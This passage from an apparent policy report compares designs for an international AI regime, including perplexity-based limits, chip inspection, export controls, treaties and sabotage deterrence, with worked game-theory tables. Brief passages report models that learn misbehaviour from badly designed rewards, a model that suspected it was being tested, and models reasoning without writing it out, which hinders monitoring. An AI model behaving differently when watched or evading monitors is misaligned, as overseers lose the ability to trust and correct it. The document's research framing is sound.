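| Hiroshima framework | Companies that take part | The OECD, through a standard questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing is required |
| Testing institutes | Developers that agree to tests | The institutes, by testing models | The institutes, on technical questions | The developer decides what to fix |

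The Hiroshima framework is the clearest case of reporting without any judgement of what is reported. The scorecards on the Seoul commitments do judge companies, but they are unofficial and no one has to act on them. No one has to act on the Panel's brief on Hugging Face either, although a company should find it harder to dismiss a critical finding from 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly than a grade from a campaign group.

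### Groundwork or cover

Supporters of these arrangements can argue that accountability needs agreed standards before it needs penalties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information, and set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, the same process produced the Montreal Protocol, which set fixed limits. Something similar has happened with AI. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators could write that duty more easily because companies had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and several had done so.

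Critics can reply by citing climate change. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, and more than 30 years later the Paris Agreement's committee still cannot tell a government that its target is too weak. Meanwhile, governments have been able to point to a long series of conferences and reports as evidence that they are acting. The ozone treaty moved faster partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but no substitute would let them give up their most capable models without losing much.

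AI companies and governments already have many ways to look accountable. A company can sign the Seoul commitments, complete the OECD's questionnaire and send speakers to Geneva without answering any question it would rather avoid. Governments can sign the Council of Europe's treaty without ratifying it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July that, without effective measurement, governance risks "becoming symbolic". Critics of the Universal Periodic Review similarly fear that reporting can become a ritual.

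The groundwork argument is strongest for arrangements that produce something a later authority could use, such as a tested method or a commitment specific enough that a breach would be clear. The safety frameworks and the institutes' joint tests do this, but the Dialogue's four areas of convergence do not. The "common understandings" due in 2027 will do so only if governments commit to specific actions. The Panel plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, which could help identify the useful ones, though it said in July that the evidence was still thin.

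## Designs for an international AI regime without a central enforcer

The UN Panel, the Seoul commitments and the other existing arrangements leave developers and their governments to decide what to do after a bad finding. Researchers, and more recently developers, have proposed stronger regimes. No world government would enforce these either, so each relies on something else, such as embarrassment, access to markets, the supply of chips, inspection or the threat of attack. All of them need a rule clear enough that outsiders can tell when someone has broken it. In late 2026, a public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed how hard such a rule is to write.

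### A limit without an agreed measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing, and better models have lower scores. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log₂ of those probabilities, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. If the probabilities in three places are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely options.

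Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level that none would pass until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They also described how OpenAI itself faced the prisoner's dilemma. It had paused training of its most capable models in September, at a competitive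 disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that passed it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, includes the figures he used. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

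| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. This barely hurts the company, because customers don't pay for low loss. But to make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the company would have to either sell a worse model or lie.

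Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). He calls this preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. OpenAI has contrary evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

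The companies' figures aren't comparable because each company used its own text and units. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with how a developer divides text into fragments. A neutral laboratory could make the figures more comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, but it would need access to unreleased models.

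Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures would describe the danger better but make the rule harder to apply. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a developer has passed the limit if two measures rise and two don't. Otherwise, an accused company will choose the measure that clears it. A limit of eight kilograms of plutonium is easier to apply because the weight is the same whoever measures it.

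The companies can continue the discussion through an agreement that six of them signed with the White House in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no Chinese counterpart that would let outsiders check both countries' developers against the same limit.

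### An investigator who can only recommend

The least demanding design is an international investigator for serious AI incidents, who would establish what happened and recommend changes. Civil aviation already works roughly this way. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash rather than assign blame, which makes it easier for manufacturers to cooperate.

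For AI, the country where the victim is could have a similar right to open an inquiry, and the developer's government would be obliged to supply records and witnesses. Australia would then have had a claim to OpenAI's transcripts after the Medicare breach, instead of depending on an email and a voluntary appearance before a committee. However, most of the evidence about an AI agent stays on the developer's computers, so an investigator would depend much more on the developer's government than after an air crash, when the wreckage is in the investigator's own country.

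Publication would be difficult too. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a lot from the public report, arguing that the details would help others go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Withholding some details for that reason seems fair, but the company made the decision alone. An international investigator could instead give member governments a confidential version and decide what the public sees.

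An investigator of this kind would probably be effective for accidents that the developer also wants to prevent. If the developer acted deliberately and wants to continue, a recommendation gives it little reason to stop, as the European Ombudsman found with the Commission's refusal to release the report on X.

### Certifying countries and closing markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. It would examine whether a government's oversight of its AI industry met international standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

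Suppose a country lets its developers train powerful models without safety testing. The organisation refuses to certify it, and other countries stop buying cars that its manufacturers designed with those models. The carmakers lose money and press their government to introduce testing. This approach, called outcasting, resembles the FATF's grey list. It also leaves each government in charge of its own companies, which will be easier for governments to accept than foreign inspectors in their laboratories. Countries with large markets but few developers, such as most EU members, would gain influence over AI built elsewhere.

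Customs officers would struggle to apply the ban, though, because a car looks the same whether or not an engineer used a forbidden model to design its brakes. The rule would work better for AI services, where the buyer usually knows whose model it is using, or for companies large enough to audit. An import ban might also violate WTO rules, and a country could challenge it at the WTO.

Later research suggests that governments could agree quite easily on broad principles but not on which models the rules cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions address much the same subjects in similar terms. Seventeen of the twenty define the models they regulate, but fifteen of those use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Such definitions are harder to align than a numerical threshold, such as an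 amount of computing power, because officials in different countries will interpret them differently.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests starting with certificates for AI systems, using the international networks through which countries already recognise one another's laboratories and certifiers. A company would have a commercial reason to take part, because its system would be tested once instead of once per market. Such certificates could be a first step towards certifying countries, but they mostly attract companies that want to sell abroad, and a developer that builds a dangerous model for its own use, or for its government, doesn't need one.

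The largest countries pose the worst difficulty, because refusing to certify the United States or China would seriously harm the other members, perhaps more than the excluded country. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a general trade-off between breadth and depth, in which a central body will probably have to restrict its membership to have strict rules or weaken its rules to attract members. In AI, the countries most able to refuse to take part are also the ones whose developers matter most.

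### Inspecting chips and data centres

An inspection agency would check what developers do rather than how well governments regulate them. Models are not physical objects, so inspectors could count the chips used to train them instead. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might use the chips that train AI models to monitor that training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that their snapshots matched the log, repeating short stretches of the training if necessary. A registry of chip sales would show how many chips a country should have.

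Random checks could take fairly little work. If a data centre holds 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them have been doing undeclared work, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the 1,000 chips are in the building, but a government could hide them elsewhere, as Iraq and North Korea hid nuclear work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines several methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. These include security features in the chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet and nobody has thoroughly tested the rest.

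*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty's inspectors have very different needs from a national regulator. The regulator can punish a company that tampers with a chip, but inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the government helped with the tampering and used a national laboratory to do it. They must also avoid learning too much, because no country will let foreigners copy its best models during an inspection.

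Counting chips may reveal less about capability than it used to. California and New York use 10²⁶ calculations as a threshold for strict safety duties. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable in the world, with less than this. Better methods had made up the difference. Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, but if methods keep improving, that number will also become too high. It would still be useful for inspectors to establish how much computing a developer used, but a low figure alone wouldn't show that the model was weak.

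### Controlling who gets chips

A government that controls the supply of chips can act without waiting for inspectors. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. Since 2022, the United States has used its influence over these companies to restrict sales to China. Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a US licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains.

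When the United States refuses to license chip exports to China, it holds back Chinese developers without anyone having to enforce the restriction inside China. But the refusal isn't a sanction, because it doesn't follow a judgement about anyone's conduct. Careful and reckless Chinese developers face the same restriction, so better testing of their models wouldn't loosen it. An international regime would have to make supply conditional, so that countries that let inspectors in get chips and countries that break the rules lose access to them. The United States would then have to give up some control over its export policy, and the regime would need another way to influence American developers, who have plenty of chips.

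China can also portray the present controls as rivalry rather than safety policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a Chinese-led report with contributors from several other countries, argues that "technological blockades" reduce the room for cooperation, and favours a system centred on the United Nations. Its contributors include people at Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, which have commercial reasons to oppose the controls. But the objection would carry weight with many governments that don't share those interests, and the regime would work well only if they recognised its judgements.

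### Treaties to halt or cap development

Some researchers want to stop the most dangerous work. In late 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the California threshold, and have inspectors track chips and check how people use them.

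A ban is simpler to check than a regime that weighs risks, because inspectors need to establish only that a large training run took place, not whether the model was safe. But a fixed cap on computing becomes looser as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would after three years produce a model that once took eight times as many. The draft therefore also bans some kinds of research. Researchers can pursue an idea without buying any chips, so checking that ban would mean watching people, which would put academic freedom at risk.

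A treaty would also take time that its supporters may not have. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, trade negotiators from 19 countries agreed on a 26 per cent tariff cut in eight months. The negotiations that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If he is right, a universal treaty would come too late, though the United States and China might reach a narrow agreement sooner.

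### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a strategy in 2025 that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks on the training run and, if these failed, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the great powers are already in something like it.

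This addresses the problem of the powerful state better than certification does, since a rival with missiles can act without anyone's vote. But it is a balance of power, which Grant and Keohane refused to call accountability. The attacker doesn't have to hear the other side's explanation first. A government might attack a harmless project because its spies misread a large electricity bill, or miss a dangerous one spread across many small sites. Nuclear deterrence is more stable in this respect because everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but it is unclear exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance.

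Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise some of these dangers. They suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and be more open about their projects. That openness might be the greatest benefit of the threat, since a state that fears attack has a reason to let inspectors show that its data centre isn't doing what rivals suspect. But after the bombing of Iran's inspected plants, the state could also decide to hide the data centre.

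### One breach under four designs

To see what each substitute adds, suppose a group of countries agrees on a limit and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, on how to measure it. A developer in one of these countries exceeds the limit. The country's government knows this but denies it because it expects to benefit from the developer's model.

The government will keep the agreement only if δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), the condition for cooperation when detection is slow. Each round is now a month, and k is the number of months before the others' response takes effect. As before, the payoff is T = 5 for cheating without a response and R = 3 for mutual compliance. The payoff after the response, P, depends on the design. Let δ be 0.95, so a benefit a year away is worth a little over half as much as the same benefit today. The delays and the values of P below are assumptions, based partly on how long similar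 bodies take.

Under a plain recommendation, an investigator reports after six months that the developer passed the limit and should withdraw the model. The government rejects the report, and the damage to its reputation lowers its monthly payoff to 4, which is still more than the 3 it would get by complying. The right-hand side of the condition is (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2, which no δ between 0 and 1 can reach. A faster investigator wouldn't help, because the damage to the government's reputation would have to lower its payoff by more than cheating raised it.

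Now suppose the recommendation is to suspend chip shipments to the developer, and it takes effect after 60 days unless every member votes against it. The UN's rule for removing names from its terrorism list works similarly. The inquiry takes six months and the waiting period two, so k = 8. If P, the government's payoff after losing the chips, is 1, the condition requires 0.95⁸ ≥ 0.5. Since 0.95⁸ is about 0.663, the government does better by complying. The result depends on how badly the government needs the chips. If it has a stockpile and P is 2, the threshold rises to about 0.667, and the deterrent narrowly fails.

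Loss of market access is a harsher penalty but probably a slower one. An organisation would have to withdraw the country's certificate, and each member would then have to pass and apply an import ban. Suppose this takes 18 months and lowers the payoff to −1. The threshold falls to 0.33, and the threat still works because 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.40. The threat would fail if the process took 24 months, and the WTO olive dispute took about twice that long.

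With permanent inspection, the agency might find the breach within a month and refer it to a council of governments, which suspends chip shipments two months later. Then k = 3, and the threat easily deters a breach. But if a powerful ally blocks the council, the offending government faces only embarrassment and its payoff returns to 4. Delay alone can also make the threat fail. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to send its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council, and 0.95¹⁵ is about 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5.

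| Design | Delay in months | Later payoff | Threshold | δᵏ at δ = 0.95 | δᵏ at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.74 (fails) | 0.53 (fails) |
| Recommendation that stands unless overridden | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 (works) | 0.43 (fails) |
| Loss of market access | 18 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.40 (works) | 0.15 (fails) |
| Inspection, and the council acts | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 (works) | 0.73 (works) |
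| Inspection, and an ally blocks the council | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.86 (fails) | 0.73 (fails) |

The last column shows the case of a government in more of a hurry, perhaps because it thinks the race will soon be over. Only inspection followed by prompt action still deters it. A regime could improve its chances by combining two of the designs, using inspectors to find the breach quickly and a suspension that takes effect unless everyone votes to stop it. An ally could then not block the response alone, although the countries that make the chips would still have to honour the suspension.

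The other members could also respond to a violation by exceeding the limit themselves, as in a grim trigger strategy. That response is unpleasant but tolerable in a tariff agreement. In an AI agreement, it would bring about the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and other countries might not believe the threat. Withholding chips or market access is a better punishment because it doesn't require anyone else to build a dangerous model.

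### When judgement comes too late

All four designs rely on judging a developer after it has done something wrong. Critics can object that this is useless in the worst cases. A recommendation can't help people who have already died in an engineered epidemic, and a state whose AI has given it a decisive lead can ignore any tribunal.

The objection is correct about those cases but doesn't apply to most incidents so far. Nobody lost a decisive advantage in the Medicare breach, and investigating it could prevent a worse one. Even a developer that might cause a catastrophe by accident would give some weight to punishment for smaller failures. The regime has to act earlier to stop a deliberate bid for dominance or an accident that nobody survives to investigate.

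One design requires developers to get approval in advance. On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for an American law. Diario TI reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. They would assess risks before each new training run, and independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

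Approval is a check rather than accountability, but it simplifies the later judgement because a tribunal only has to decide whether the developer had permission, not whether the model was dangerous. An international regime can't physically stop an unapproved training run, just as it can't stop an unapproved reactor, so it still needs someone to notice the run and respond in time.

Early warning can provide some of that time. Pachocki likes perplexity partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so an inspector inside the company could raise the alarm while the model was unfinished. Kaplan accepts this use of loss, though he rejects it as the main basis for a limit. A false alarm at this stage causes a delay, which is much less harmful than wrongly excluding a country from world trade.

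Governments could also set limits in stages, each low enough that passing it does no irreversible harm. The distance between stages should depend on how fast the regime can respond. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to get from the first limit to a decisive lead, and the regime needs eight to detect and answer a breach, which leaves a margin of four months. If development becomes twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic over a year, the developer needs only six months and the regime responds two months too late. Staged limits therefore need a faster response or wider safety margins as AI development speeds up, and a treaty with fixed limits will tend to become less safe every year.

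How quickly inspectors must find a breach also depends on how far apart the rivals are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. It concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. On those figures, a secret Chinese breach wouldn't immediately be decisive, and inspectors would have some months to find it. China has no lead to protect it against an American breach, so it would have reason to demand faster inspection or a lower limit for American developers.

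Such estimates may not reassure politicians. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. A government that will accept a limit only once its lead feels safe can put off an agreement indefinitely if it never says how large that lead must be.

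### Who holds the regime's officials to account

An agency strong enough to do all this could do serious harm itself. Its inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, and a leaked model could spread the danger they were meant to contain. A country could lose its chips or its export markets because of the agency's findings. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. Intelligence services would have a much stronger incentive to exploit inspections by an AI agency.

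Companies would also have good reason to court the officials of a central institution. Cihon and colleagues warn that such an institution can be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one body to influence. They add that scattered institutions are also vulnerable, since only powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting. An inspector who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a conflict of interest under either arrangement.

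The agency's head would most obviously answer to the member states, but these include the governments the agency inspects. If they could dismiss the head at will, they might do so after an adverse finding about a powerful member. A single fixed term and several years' guaranteed funding would help, as the troubles of the UN's Ombudsperson suggest. Members could still remove the head for misconduct, but only after an independent panel had found it. Inspectors could also be banned from working for developers for some years after leaving, and paid enough to make the ban tolerable.

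People outside the member governments also need a way to bring claims and complaints against the agency. The fishworkers at Mundra found that an international organisation's immunity can block claims by people it has harmed, and a developer whose secrets an inspector sold might face the same obstacle. The founding treaty could let an independent tribunal award compensation for leaks and wrongful suspensions. It could also give a complaints office access to the agency's files and open that office to people in non-member countries, including victims who believe the agency ignored their case.

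The tribunal's judges and the head of the complaints office would need overseers too, and those overseers would need their own. No arrangement avoids this regress. National democracies manage it by having auditors, courts, parliaments and newspapers watch one another, so that a corrupt official has to deceive several bodies with different interests. An AI agency could copy some of that by having a second team, chosen by different governments, repeat a sample of its inspections. If the two teams disagreed about how many chips a data centre held, the agency's head would have to explain why.
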